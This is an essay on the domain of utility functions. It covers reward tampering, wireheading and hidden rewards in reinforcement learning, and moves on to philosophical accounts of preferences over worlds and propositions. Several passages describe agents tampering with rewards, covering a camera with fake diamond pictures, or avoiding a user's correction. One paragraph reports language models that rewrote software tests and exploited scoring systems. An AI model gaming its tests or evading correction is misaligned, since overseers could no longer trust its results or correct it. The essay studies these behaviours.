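One repair is to give the agent its own utility function instead of a reward supplied by the environment. Daniel Dewey proposed this in *Learning What to Value* (2011), on the grounds that an agent built to maximise reward has a goal that does not match human goals. The agent predicts what would follow from each action and scores the prediction with its current utility function. In the notation of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), an ordinary reinforcement learner at step *k* maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₜ) over future steps *t*, where *s*ₜ is the state of the world and *θ*ₜ represents the reward function in place at step *t*. The repaired agent instead maximises the sum of *R*(*s*ₜ; *θ*ₖ). It gains nothing by rewriting its function to give everything the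 maximum score, because it judges the resulting future by the function it has before the rewrite.

This stops an agent from tampering with its reward function, but the agent can still feed the function false information. Everitt and colleagues use a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid to illustrate both kinds of tampering. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function favours rocks by mistake until a visit to the user corrects it. At two squares, the robot can also change the settings itself.

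An ordinary reward maximiser sets the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. A robot that evaluates the future with its current reward function leaves the rewards alone, but it may still avoid the user, because it would stop collecting rocks after a correction. Everitt and colleagues also describe a robot that plans as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. That robot has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

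In another version of the grid, the reward function depends only on what the robot's camera shows, and the robot can cover the lens with little pictures of diamonds. Scoring the future with the present function doesn't prevent this, because the pictures don't change the function, which still assigns the maximum reward to a view full of diamonds.

To rule this out, the utility function has to apply to something other than the view. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), starts from his own dogs. They are out of sight, he can't hear them, and he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He is judging by his mental model of the dogs, which he built from observations, and not by anything he observes at the moment. His agents do the same. They learn a model of the environment and compute

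*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*) · *u*(*h*, *z*),

where *z* runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states. Although Hibbard writes the result as a function of *h*, it is an expected utility, like the 0.88 for the missing friend after the letter came. The dogs' happiness is part of *z*.

One of his examples amounts to betting on a coin that the environment tosses every fourth step. At each step, the agent bets on which side will be up at the next step. If it watches the coin, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so its average utility is 0.875. It also has a box that can show it whichever side it likes. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the coin and is right only half the time, so its utility drops to 0.5. But if its utility came from matching the side it *sees*, the box could always show the side it had bet on, raising its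 utility from 0.875 to 1.

Hibbard explains the result by saying that his agents need accurate estimates of the hidden state. That is true of the coin, because seeing it helps the agent bet, but it isn't true in general. If an owner could do nothing for his dogs, he could care about them very much and still not look, because covering his eyes wouldn't change their expected happiness. The owner's utility function differs from one over observations in that a false picture of happy dogs adds nothing to it.

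An agent's record of its own actions also helps here. If the history includes ordering a forged letter, the letter's arrival is no evidence that the friend is well. The forger's pill erases the memory of the order, so a person who judged each future by what they would believe in it would still buy both the letter and the pill. Everitt and colleagues have the agent judge future histories with its current model of the world, and by that standard the pill changes only what the person will later believe.

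This repair requires the designer to specify in advance what counts as a dog, and an algorithm to find something in the learned model that fits the description. Hibbard accepts that the algorithm may find nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. This problem does not arise when the utility function is defined over inputs.

### Which signal in the brain?

Whether any of this describes people is an open question. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them turn on the current themselves. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats soon became addicted to pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep.

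A few people with implanted electrodes have behaved similarly. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues reported the case of a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back soon after. Her demands look like wireheading, but her begging is hard to explain if her utility was the sum of the signal, since someone who wanted only that would have kept the device away from her relatives.

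The rats and the patient may not have been enjoying themselves. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues took "wanting" and "liking" to be two sides of one thing. Most of the field accepted Roy Wise's hypothesis that dopamine signals in the brain produce pleasure. Berridge changed his mind after experiments on rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine. These rats no longer went after food, but when sugar touched their tongues they still made the facial movements that go with enjoying it.

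*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Terry Robinson, who attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile ones that do not depend on it. According to *Reward Processing and Circuit Dysregulation in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, liking depends mainly on the brain's opioid system, at small sites called hotspots. *The Experience of Pleasure* notes that these hotspots overlap only partly with what neuroscientists call the brain's reward system. "Wanting" in Berridge's sense is a craving set off by cues, so it also differs from an ordinary desire with a goal that the person could state.

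Anyone who says that a person's utility is the sum of their rewards has to say which brain signal is the reward. If it is the dopamine signal, the best possible life could be one of intense craving with little enjoyment. If it is activity in the hedonic hotspots, the view becomes a kind of hedonism about what people want, and some people's refusal to enter the experience machine is evidence against that. One could also define the reward as whatever mix of the two signals best fits what the person would choose on reflection, but then the person's preferences determine what counts as the reward, and the reward no longer explains them.

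The signal also doesn't seem to depend only on current sensory input. *Reward Function Design*, an essay by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, gives the example of a big spider. If being near one felt bad only while it was in view, people could stop the feeling by closing their eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain's reward system responds to the belief that a spider is nearby, and to the belief that a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away. This makes the human signal harder to fool than a camera, although a convincing forged letter would still fool it.

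Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, has a more general objection to equating a person's values with reward. A reward is a number that arrives at a certain time, with no description of the world attached. But some of what people value shows up in how they divide the world into options. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now a sincere atheist. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, which leads her to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would have. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values something about her old life. This may be a habit she would drop if someone pointed it out, rather than a value. Even so, it affects what she chooses, and a list of her rewards would leave it out.

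### Being trained by reward and wanting it

Even if neuroscientists agreed on a signal, it would not follow that people want the signal. In a common form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate *Q* of how good each action is in each state. After acting, it updates the estimate by the rule

*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + *α* · (*r* + *γ* · *Q*(best next action) − *Q*(old)),

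where *α* sets the speed of learning and *γ* discounts the future. Say the old estimate is 4, the reward is 6, nothing follows and *α* is 0.5. The new estimate is 5. When the agent next has to choose, it compares its estimates. The reward has already had its effect by changing one of them, and the agent need not have any idea that rewards exist.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues more generally that reward strengthens whatever processing in the agent led to it. If an agent gets its rewards by bringing diamonds to a goal area, those rewards may strengthen a tendency to seek diamonds. If the agent has never tampered with the reward signal, no reward has strengthened a tendency to tamper.

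This reply doesn't apply to AIXI, which by definition predicts its rewards and plans to maximise them. Byrnes broadly agrees with Turner but adds in *Reward Function Design* that continued training tends to bring an agent's motivations closer to the reward function, including any errors in it, and that wireheading is a special case of this. An agent that presses the lever once, perhaps by accident, gets an enormous reward. Whether an agent comes to want the signal therefore depends on what it happens to try and whether it keeps learning afterwards.

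Experiments on language models since 2025 have produced evidence both for and against the idea that models pursue their reward signal. Models rewarded for passing software tests have sometimes learned to rewrite the tests, and some went on to exploit scoring systems in tasks unlike those they had trained on. One would expect this of a model that pursues the signal, but a model that rewrites a test may instead be pursuing a passing test, because the same edit achieves both. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when models were told during training that such tricks were acceptable, they still learned them but were much less likely to misbehave in other ways. Because models rewarded for the same behaviour developed different dispositions, the rewards alone can't have determined what they ended up pursuing.

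The clearest human example is how people treat addictive drugs. Many people who have never taken heroin avoid it because they expect it to be so rewarding that they would want more. In Byrnes's terms, the brain's reward function would rate the drug as good, but people choose by a learned estimate of value, which rates it as bad. Some people with addictions change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the high. If their utility were the sum of their future rewards, taking naltrexone could still make sense as a way to avoid the misery of addiction. But someone maximizing that sum would accept a lifelong high that did no harm to their health or mood, and plenty of people would turn that down.

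## States that some experiment could detect

Hibbard's dog owner cares whether his dogs are happy while they are out of sight, so his utility depends on a hidden state. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, proposes that utility may depend on things the agent never perceives, provided that some experiment could estimate them, whether or not anyone runs it.

Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone's life in Africa. She will probably never see the result, so a utility function over her observations would give the donation no more value than the receipt. But a doctor could examine the person she hopes to save, so Alice's utility can depend on that person's health. A utility function can also depend on the killings in *The Pointers Problem* that no picture shows, because a visitor could find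 the graves.

### Rewards that count when nobody sees them

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill is still bad, even though nobody reacts and the floor may dry before the owner comes home. In the paper's framework, the environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate process, the monitor, either reveals it to the agent or hides it. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of all rewards, including hidden ones.

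The experiments compared several learning rules on grids of nine squares. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.2 for each step on which a monitor showed it its rewards. On the harder grids, some squares carried a penalty of 10. An agent that counted every hidden reward as 0 crossed the penalty squares with the monitor off and turned it on only where it could collect a positive reward. Another agent, which skipped every step with a hidden reward, learned nothing about moving without the monitor, so it kept using the monitor and losing reward. The best agent recorded the average reward it had seen for each move from each square and used that average whenever the monitor was off. It learned the optimal policy on every grid.

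This works because the agent can see each reward in some circumstances and the monitor never reports a false one. If the monitor hides every reward, no agent can learn the best policy.

### Two hypotheses with identical observations

Kosoy gives an example of a problem that no agent can learn. An agent has two buttons, *a*₊ and *a*₋. Whichever it presses, it sees the same blank screen. Behind the screen, the world is in a starting state with reward 1/2, a good state with reward 1, or a bad state with reward 0. Under hypothesis *T*₊, pressing *a*₊ always leads to the good state and *a*₋ to the bad one. Under *T*₋, it is the other way round.

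No mistake is permanent here, since one press of the right button leads to the good state from anywhere. The agent also knows exactly how much each state is worth. But it will never find out which button is right, because both hypotheses predict a blank screen after every press. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whatever condition the monster is in.

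One might try to avoid the problem by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given the observation history *h*:

*ER*(*h*) = Σₛ *P*(*s* | *h*) · *R*(*s*).

Kosoy calls this the "perceived effective reward". It resembles Hibbard's formula, and the agent can always calculate it. The replacement doesn't change any policy's expected utility, because averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average. In the case of the missing friend, expected utility is about 0.88 after a letter and 0.45 after silence. The chance of a letter is 0.34, so the average is 0.34 · 0.88 + 0.66 · 0.45, or about 0.60, the same as the expected utility before the post came.

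However, the replacement changes the agent's *regret*, which is how much less it can expect to get than an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Suppose the agent thinks the two hypotheses equally likely and discounts each later step by a further factor of *γ* = 0.9. Its expected reward is 1/2 per step whatever it does, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. An agent that knew the right button would get 0.5 at first and 1 at every later step, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.5. The regret is therefore 4.5, nearly half of what the informed agent gets. But the effective reward is 1/2 even after the right button, so on that measure the informed agent also gets 5, the regret is zero, and the agent seems to have nothing to learn.

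### Instrumental states and the experiments that measure them

Kosoy lets rewards depend only on differences that could show up in observations. An *instrumental state* gives the probability of each next observation, for every action the agent might take and every sequence of events that might come first. Two hidden states count as the same instrumental state if every policy would produce the same observations from both, with the same probabilities. The three states behind the blank screen are therefore one instrumental state.

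An *instrumental reward function* *R* assigns a number to each instrumental state and meets two conditions. It is affine, which means that for any instrumental states *μ* and *ν* and any probability *p*,

*R*(*pμ* + (1 − *p*)*ν*) = *p* · *R*(*μ*) + (1 − *p*) · *R*(*ν*).

The mixture on the left produces observations as if they came from *μ* with probability *p* and from *ν* otherwise. Similarly, the colour of a face-down card might already be fixed, or chance might settle it only when someone turns the card over. If no experiment could distinguish these cases, a person who cared which was true would be valuing something undetectable.

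The function must also be continuous, so two instrumental states that predict the same observations for long enough must have nearly the same value. This excludes some preferences that sound ordinary, such as wanting humanity never to die out. A simpler preference of the same form assigns a utility of 1 if nobody ever presses a certain button and 0 if someone eventually does. A world where the first press comes in a million years is indistinguishable until then from a world without a press, yet their utilities differ by 1. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses a similar button to argue against requiring utility to be computable.

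Kosoy's Theorem 1 says that the functions meeting both conditions are exactly those that some experiment can estimate. An experiment consists of a policy *π* that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded score *r*(*h*) for the history it produces. The expected score of any such experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which it began. Conversely, every continuous affine function *R* with values between 0 and 1 can be written as

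*R*(*μ*) = E[*r*(*h*)], where *h* comes from running *π* in *μ*,

for some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

A score can lie outside the range of the utilities it estimates. Suppose a doctor can check a child only with a single blood test, which is right 80 per cent of the time, and Alice's utility is 1 if the child is healthy and 0 if the child has malaria. If a negative result scores 4/3 and a positive result −1/3, the expected score is 0.8 · 4/3 − 0.2 · 1/3 = 1 for a healthy child and 0.2 · 4/3 − 0.8 · 1/3 = 0 for an infected one. Neither score is a possible value of Alice's utility, but the expected score equals her utility in both cases. A less reliable test needs more extreme scores. If it is right 51 per cent of the time, they are 25.5 and −24.5. At 50 per cent no scores work, because the result carries no information about whether the child is infected.

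Instrumental reward functions also keep the main advantage of a utility function over observations, which is that an agent can replace its model without facing de Blanc's problem of translating its goal. This is possible because any model that predicts observations determines which instrumental state each of its hidden states belongs to. The cook's model and the microbiologist's, for example, both predict how an egg would smell if someone cracked it. A utility function over smells has no smell to score until someone cracks the egg, but an instrumental reward function already gives the unbroken egg a value.

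The designer still has to choose the right experiment. If the experiment is to look through a camera, an agent can wirehead by covering the lens with pictures of diamonds. It gains nothing from the pictures if the experiment is to uncover the lens and then look.

### The box with a shutter

Kosoy imagines an AI that wants paperclips and has access to a black box. Levers on the outside control mechanical arms that can bend the scrap metal inside. Mice in the box wreck things, and the sounds from it give only a rough idea of what is happening. The AI can look in through a shuttered window, but opening it makes the arms thrash about and ruin whatever they have made.

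Suppose there are 100 rounds and two lever settings, one of which keeps a paperclip in the box. The AI thinks each setting is equally likely to work. If it never looks, it can expect a paperclip in about 50 rounds. If it uses two rounds to try one setting and open the shutter, it learns which setting works and can keep a paperclip in the box for the other 98, though it won't see any of them. An AI that wanted to *see* paperclips would keep opening the shutter, destroying one each time.

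Kosoy also proves that an agent can learn to do well with rewards like these. The proof covers a simpler case, in which the agent sees the whole state but doesn't know what that state is worth. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that has to sort balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold and which are silver, but has to run an experiment to find out which metal is heavier. The agent in the proof alternates between acting as if a hypothesis were true and running the reward experiment. It picks the hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones.

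If no mistake is irreversible and the experiment doesn't take too long on average, a patient agent's regret per round is at most a constant times

∛((1 − *γ*) · ln(1/(1 − *γ*))).

When *γ* rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the number of future rounds the agent cares about grows from roughly 100 to 10,000, and this expression falls from 0.36 to 0.10. For an agent that sees its rewards, the bound has a square root instead of a cube root and falls from 0.21 to 0.03 over the same range. So hidden rewards slow learning but don't prevent it. With the blank screen, however, regret per round rises towards 1/2 as *γ* increases.

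### Smiles, simulations and the dead

Suppose a man wants his wife's smile at dinner to be real, and she is a good enough actor to fool him. The instrumental state includes what she would say if he asked her next month, what he would read if he opened her diary, and what a brain scan would show. If any of these would differ between a real smile and a faked one, his utility can depend on how she feels, even if he never asks, reads or scans anything. In the same way, Nozick's parent can want a child's partner to be faithful, as long as someone could in principle find out about any affairs.

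If her imitation of happiness would pass every test the man could ever arrange, her real and false smiles belong to the same instrumental state, so on this view he cannot prefer one to the other. Such an imitation may be impossible, because she would have to behave in every circumstance as if she were happy without being happy. But if it is possible, he can surely still want her happiness to be real.

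An experiment could detect many simulations. Nozick's original customers leave the tank every two years, so they could detect it by waiting. Even Crisp's lives A and B, which feel the same from beginning to end, can be different instrumental states, because the definition covers what would have happened if the person had acted differently. The machine in life B might be programmed for a novelist's life and break down if she decided to become a dentist. Kosoy's position therefore allows some preferences for reality that a utility function over experiences cannot represent. It excludes only the preference against a simulation that never ends and responds to every possible action exactly as the real world would.

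Kosoy also considers "semi-instrumental" functions, which depend on the observation history as well as the present instrumental state. Such a function could give a lower value to life in the flawless simulation for a person who signed up for it, but not for someone born there. Kosoy prefers the narrower class because, for any policy, however foolish, some semi-instrumental function makes it the best one.

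The wishes of the dead raise the same difficulty in a more familiar setting. A grandfather wanted his ashes scattered either at sea or on a mountain, but he told nobody which and left no trace of his wish. His family want to do what he wanted, so they are in the same position as the agent with two buttons. If he once told his granddaughter, her own history determines which choice respects his wish, and a semi-instrumental function can represent her desire to respect it.

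If the only evidence of what the grandfather wanted is an unread letter, an instrumental function can assign different values to a right choice and a wrong one while the letter exists. Once the letter burns, the two possibilities become the same instrumental state and have the same value. Depending on that value, a family who suspected they had chosen wrongly might have a reason to burn the letter, even though burning it wouldn't change what the grandfather wanted.

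### After the agent's death

Kosoy admits that self-sacrifice is a problem for the theory. A bodyguard robot may have to take a fatal bullet to save the person it protects. In Kosoy's formalism, observations never end, so the simplest way to model death is a special observation that the agent receives at every step afterwards. Since no action can change this observation, death is a single instrumental state with a single value *c*, and the robot values a death that saves the person the same as one that doesn't. If *c* is high enough, the robot will die even when its death saves no one, and if *c* is low, it won't sacrifice itself at all. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions have a similar limitation, because they cannot depend on what happens after a history stops.

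One alternative is to model the dead agent as a ghost that keeps observing the world but can't affect it. For example, an AI connected to a camera might expect the video to continue after its shutdown. Kosoy considers this too fragile to guarantee sensible behaviour. Another alternative is to allow many states of being dead, which look the same to the agent but have different rewards. This makes self-sacrifice rational in some circumstances, but it gives up both the requirement that rewards be detectable and the guarantee of learning that depends on it.

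Kosoy's most promising suggestion, by Kosoy's own assessment, is to give the agent an advisor who already knows which irreversible acts are worthwhile. The agent defers to the advisor about states in which the agent no longer exists. Kosoy speculates that people who die for their families or for a greater good are following such advice from society. On this account, which Kosoy finds intuitive, an individual can sensibly make such a sacrifice but humanity as a whole cannot, because nobody would be left to advise it. Yet someone could want the forests to survive after the last person has died, and it is hard to see why that wish should depend on anyone being there to give advice or see the forests.

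### Undetectable differences

The main objection to Kosoy's position is that it makes undetectable differences worthless by definition. A utility function over experiences rules out in advance wanting a friend to be well. An instrumental reward function also rules out some preferences in advance, but fewer of them.

These preferences also arise in problems more ordinary than the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, studied models that describe a state only by the observations it predicts, and derived what amounts to the finite version of Kosoy's affine condition. Of 63 problems, nearly all from a standard collection, 8 had rewards that failed this condition. In one, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picking up a load at one end and dropping it at the other. It observes only whether it is at the loading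 end, at the unloading end or in between, and carrying a load doesn't affect what it observes, then or later. The closest reward function that depends only on predicted observations gives half the reward at each end, loaded or not, so the best plan under it is to go to one end and stay there. That plan scored 0.6 on the original task, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

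The corridor agent could remember which end it visited last and work out from that whether it was loaded, so a semi-instrumental function would be enough. Still, the example suggests that when people write down what they want, they do not naturally limit themselves to what later observations could confirm.

Kosoy replies that no agent could learn to serve values that depend on undetectable differences. This is true in the blank-screen case, but an agent can have good reasons for a choice without being able to learn from the results. If it starts out 70 per cent confident in *T*₊, pressing *a*₊ has an expected reward of 0.7 per step and *a*₋ only 0.3, though it will never find out whether it was right. The grandfather's family are in a similar position if he loved sailing and complained about hills.

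One source of their confidence is similar cases that people can check. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained neural networks to predict a plant-watering robot's rewards from those it had seen. The predictions sometimes led to nearly optimal behaviour even when some rewards were never visible and no policy was guaranteed to be the best. In other cases the agent extrapolated wrongly and behaved badly. To reduce this risk, Mohammedalamen and Bowling had the agent sample several reward models and plan for the ones under which it would do worst.

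Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, go further and assume that every reward the agent can never see is as low as possible. They prove that their algorithm learns the best policy under that assumption in a reasonable number of steps. In their illustration, there are gold bars above the agent, a snake to its right, and to its left something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent takes the gold. Caution is reasonable there, but the rule can't decide between the two buttons in the blank screen case, because both have the same worst case.

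A parent who followed the same rule would not buy life insurance. The parent can see the premiums but will never see the payout, so under the rule they would assume the worst about their children's future with or without a policy, and the premiums would be wasted. Many parents buy life insurance anyway, because they expect it to help their children.

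## Physical states of the world, and propositions as an alternative

A parent who buys life insurance wants their children to do well after the parent dies. One way to represent this wish is to make the domain of the parent's utility function as large as possible, so that it ranges over world states. A world state *w* describes everything that ever happens in the universe, including how the children are doing at forty. The function can therefore assign a higher number to worlds in which they are doing well, even if no experiment detects the difference and nobody observes it.

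### Reductive utility

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses the name "reductive utility" for a strict version of this idea, with three tenets:

1. A world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a rational agent's beliefs are about which world is the actual one.
2. A utility function *U* that assigns a number to each world represents the agent's preferences.
3. *U* is computable, meaning that a computer program could work out its value.

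Demski describes the view in order to reject it. He doesn't recall anyone defending it outside conversation, but he expects that many people accept a good part of it.

Under the first tenet, the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings. Statements about this stuff, such as where each particle is and how fast it is moving, determine everything else, so a marriage or a symphony is a pattern among the particles. Thomas Nagel called such a description the "view from nowhere", because it isn't made from any observer's standpoint. Demski allows one addition, facts about where in the universe a person is.

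The second tenet rules out moral facts beyond the physical ones. Suppose a cook knows the position of every particle in a lobster and still wonders whether it would be wrong to boil it alive. If the cook's utility is a function of the physical world, those positions determine how bad the boiling is. The cook can only be unsure what value their own utility function assigns to it.

This view handles several wishes that caused trouble for narrower domains. The grandfather told nobody where he wanted his ashes scattered, but his brain was in some physical state when he made up his mind. A complete history of the universe includes that state, even if he left no trace of the wish. A bodyguard can rank a death that saves someone above a death that doesn't, and a person can want the forests to outlive humanity. The view also covers someone who cares only about how life feels, provided that experiences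 depend on what happens physically.

Reductive utility excludes some wishes. A woman who wants her dead brother to be in heaven wants something that no arrangement of particles would bring about, unless heaven is a physical place. A defender of reductive utility can say that her wish, like a wish for ghosts to be happy, refers to nothing. But she still wants it, and she might give up a good deal for it.

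### Preferences that are older than physics

The main difficulty with the second tenet is that *U* must include a way to identify people, beauty and consciousness from particles. A mother in 1300 who wanted her son to come home from a war had never heard of quarks, so it seems odd to say that her utility function took quark positions as its input.

Whether this is a serious problem depends on what a utility function is supposed to be. If it is something the mother used to make decisions, she plainly didn't have one of this kind. But she might have had one if it is a theorist's summary of her preferences, because a theorist who knew both her concepts and modern physics could work out which configurations of quarks contain her son at home, and give those a higher number.

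But the theorist would have to start from her concept of her son and translate it into physics, so her concept determines the function, and the theorist only expresses it in terms of quarks. The translation also has to give an answer where her concept may not have one, as with the missing friend who lost all memory of earlier life.

Physical theories also change. If quarks turn out to be vibrating strings, a utility function that takes quarks as its input no longer applies. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis. The mother's wish for her son doesn't seem to depend on whether quarks are strings.

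Kosoy agrees with Demski at least that an agent shouldn't have to know microscopic physics before it can want anything. Kosoy would therefore define utility over the world as described in whatever terms the agent's goals use. The agent learns microscopic physics later, as a finer model of how the things it cares about behave.

### A button to push some day

The argument for the third tenet is that an agent has to use its utility function, and it is hard to see how anyone could use a function that no program can evaluate. People who think of the brain as a kind of computer may struggle to say what an uncomputable preference would be.

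Each world can be written as an infinite string of 0s and 1s. *U* is computable if some program can take any such string and a tolerance *ε*, and eventually stop and print a number within *ε* of the string's utility. Because the program stops, it reads only finitely many digits. Two worlds that share those digits produce the same printed number, so their utilities can differ by at most 2*ε*. Computable utility functions are therefore continuous, meaning that digits far enough along the string make almost no difference to utility.

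In Demski's counterexample, you can push a button on any day you like. Your utility *U* is 10 if you ever push it and −10 if you never do. Let the *n*th digit be 1 if you push the button on day *n* and 0 if you don't. Suppose a program computes *U*. Given the string 000… and a tolerance of 1, it must print a number between −11 and −9. Suppose it reads the first 1,000 digits before it stops. If you first push the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same 1,000 zeros and prints the same number, but the utility is 10. The same thing happens however many digits it reads, so no program computes *U*.

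This is a version of the procrastination paradox. On any given day you lose nothing by waiting until tomorrow, but if you wait every day you end up with −10. In another version there is a different agent each day, and an agent succeeds if it or any later agent pushes the button. Each agent pushes only if it can't prove that a later one will. If every agent trusts the next one's reasoning, each concludes that a later agent will push the button, so none of them ever does.

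Many ordinary wishes have the same form. Someone may want scholars to decipher a lost script someday, no matter when. The difficulty would disappear if the world were certain to end on a known date, because a program could read every digit up to that date. But a person can have this wish without any opinion about when the world will end.

Demski objects to an attempt to save computability by describing the worlds differently. The attempt adds a digit to the front of the string, which is 1 if you ever push the button, so that a program needs to read only that digit. Demski replies that this notation allows the string 1000…, which would mean that you push the button but not on any day, and no world is like that. You could also never observe the extra digit, since you can see only whether you have pushed the button so far.

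The button example would meet a weaker requirement. Wyeth and Hutter use "lower semicomputable" functions, meaning that a program can produce estimates that never fall and that approach the right value. For the button, the program starts at −10 and changes its estimate to 10 if it finds a 1. If you never push, the estimate of −10 is correct from the start, though the program can never establish that it is final. But the wish that humanity never die out fails even this weaker test, because the estimate would have to start high and fall if people went extinct. It would be strange if a person could want something to happen some day but could not want something never to happen.

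Wyeth and Hutter also require continuity, because without it there may be no best plan. In their example, pushing the button for the first time on day *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, and never pushing it is worth 0. Day 2 is worth 0.5, day 10 is worth 0.9, and whichever day you choose, the next would have been better. Kosoy thinks discontinuous utility functions are poorly motivated, partly for this reason. Demski would accept a limit on how much an agent loses instead. An agent that pushes on day 100 does less than 0.01 worse than it would under any other plan, which seems tolerable. This problem doesn't arise in Demski's own button example, because pushing the button today gets the full 10.

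None of this is a reason to reject worlds as the domain of utility. As *The Pointers Problem* explained, people choose between acts all the time without being able to evaluate the utility of a whole world, so someone who accepts the first two tenets can drop the third. Demski later admitted that he had included computability in the view to make several points at once, and that the result was a false dichotomy. Only the difficulty about quarks bears on what people's preferences are about.

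### Values for propositions

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory lets people have preferences in their own terms. Jeffrey developed the theory and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its axioms in the 1960s. The theory assigns both probabilities and values to propositions, such as "my son comes home". Acts are also propositions, ones the agent can make true.

Let *P*(*A*) be the probability a person gives to proposition *A*, and *V*(*A*) the value they give to its being true. If *A* and *B* can't both be true, then

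*V*(*A* or *B*) = [*P*(*A*)*V*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*V*(*B*)] / [*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)].

So the value of "*A* or *B*" is an average of the two values, with more weight on the likelier one.

Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) illustrates this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. Suppose a woman gives probability 0.19 to swimming without cramp, which has value 10, and 0.01 to swimming with cramp, which has value −30. The value of swimming is then (1.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 8.

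Savage treats the swim as a consequence with its own utility. But its value depends on how likely cramp is, and Broome points out that the value of cramp depends in turn on how likely she is to drown. If cramp without drowning has a value of −10, drowning has a value of −2,010, and one swimmer in a hundred with cramp drowns, we get the −30 for swimming with cramp. If she learns that a lifeguard will be there, which halves the risk of drowning, that value rises to −20 and the value of swimming rises to 8.5. These values change because her beliefs do, even though she wants the same things as before.

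In Bolker's version of the theory, the set of propositions is "atomless", which means that any proposition with a probability above zero can be divided into more detailed ones without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can always divide a proposition by asking how some coin would land if tossed. No proposition is detailed enough to describe exactly one world. Demski thinks this matches how people imagine things, since one can always add another detail to an imagined world.

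The missing friend example shows why a person does not need complete worlds. Suppose "my friend is living happily" has a value of 1 and a probability of 0.6, and its negation has a value of 0. The proposition "a genuine report arrives" then has a value of about 0.88, and "I have a letter forged" has a value of 0.60, the same as doing nothing. So a value function over propositions can represent someone who cares about the friend and not just about the news. If only the friend's happiness matters, every more detailed version of "my friend is living happily" also has a value of 1, and the person has no reason to divide it further.

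Assigning values to propositions is closer to how people think about decisions. Savage knew that nobody considers the whole universe before making an omelette, so he applied his theory to "small worlds", which in this case contain a few eggs and a bowl. If the cook remembers that a guest is allergic to eggs, the small world has to expand to include the guest. Jeffrey's averaging formula can be used to work out how the values in the smaller world should fit with those in the larger one. Demski writes that he finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions".

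Someone who thinks utility ranges over world states can fairly reply that people needn't imagine every world to have a utility function over all of them, just as nobody has to think of every number to understand squaring. But squaring comes with a rule that covers all numbers, and a person who wants a friend to be happy may have no such rule for worlds.

### Are the worlds really gone?

The difference between the two domains is smaller than it first appears. Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and Broome explains Jeffrey's theory in this way. Bolker shows in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* how to get from one domain to the other. Start with a utility *u*(*s*) for each point *s*, add up the utility over all the points in *A*, weighted by probability, and divide by the probability of *A*:

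*V*(*A*) = (∫ₐ *u*(*s*) d*P*(*s*)) / *P*(*A*).

This has the same form as density, which is mass divided by volume. A geologist can state the density of every piece of a rock, however small, without assigning a density to any point. Similarly, a person can have a value for every proposition without having a utility for any world.

So anyone who has a utility function over worlds also has values for propositions. Demski had heard that one can also derive a utility function over worlds from values for propositions, but had not been able to find the construction. If it exists, it apparently proves that a suitable function exists without giving a way to calculate it.

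Broome grants that complete possible worlds are plausible candidates for outcomes whose value doesn't depend on any further probabilities. Someone who knew everything would have no uncertain possibilities to average over. Propositions have the advantage that a person who knows very little can have values for them, and nobody needs to decide what a complete description of the universe would contain.

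*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* adds two arguments for Jeffrey's theory as a model of an agent that is part of the world it thinks about. First, the agent can have beliefs about itself, because "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other. In Savage's theory, acts are separate from states of the world and have no probability. Second, Savage's theory requires the agent to have preferences between all possible assignments of consequences to states, such as an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it considers possible.

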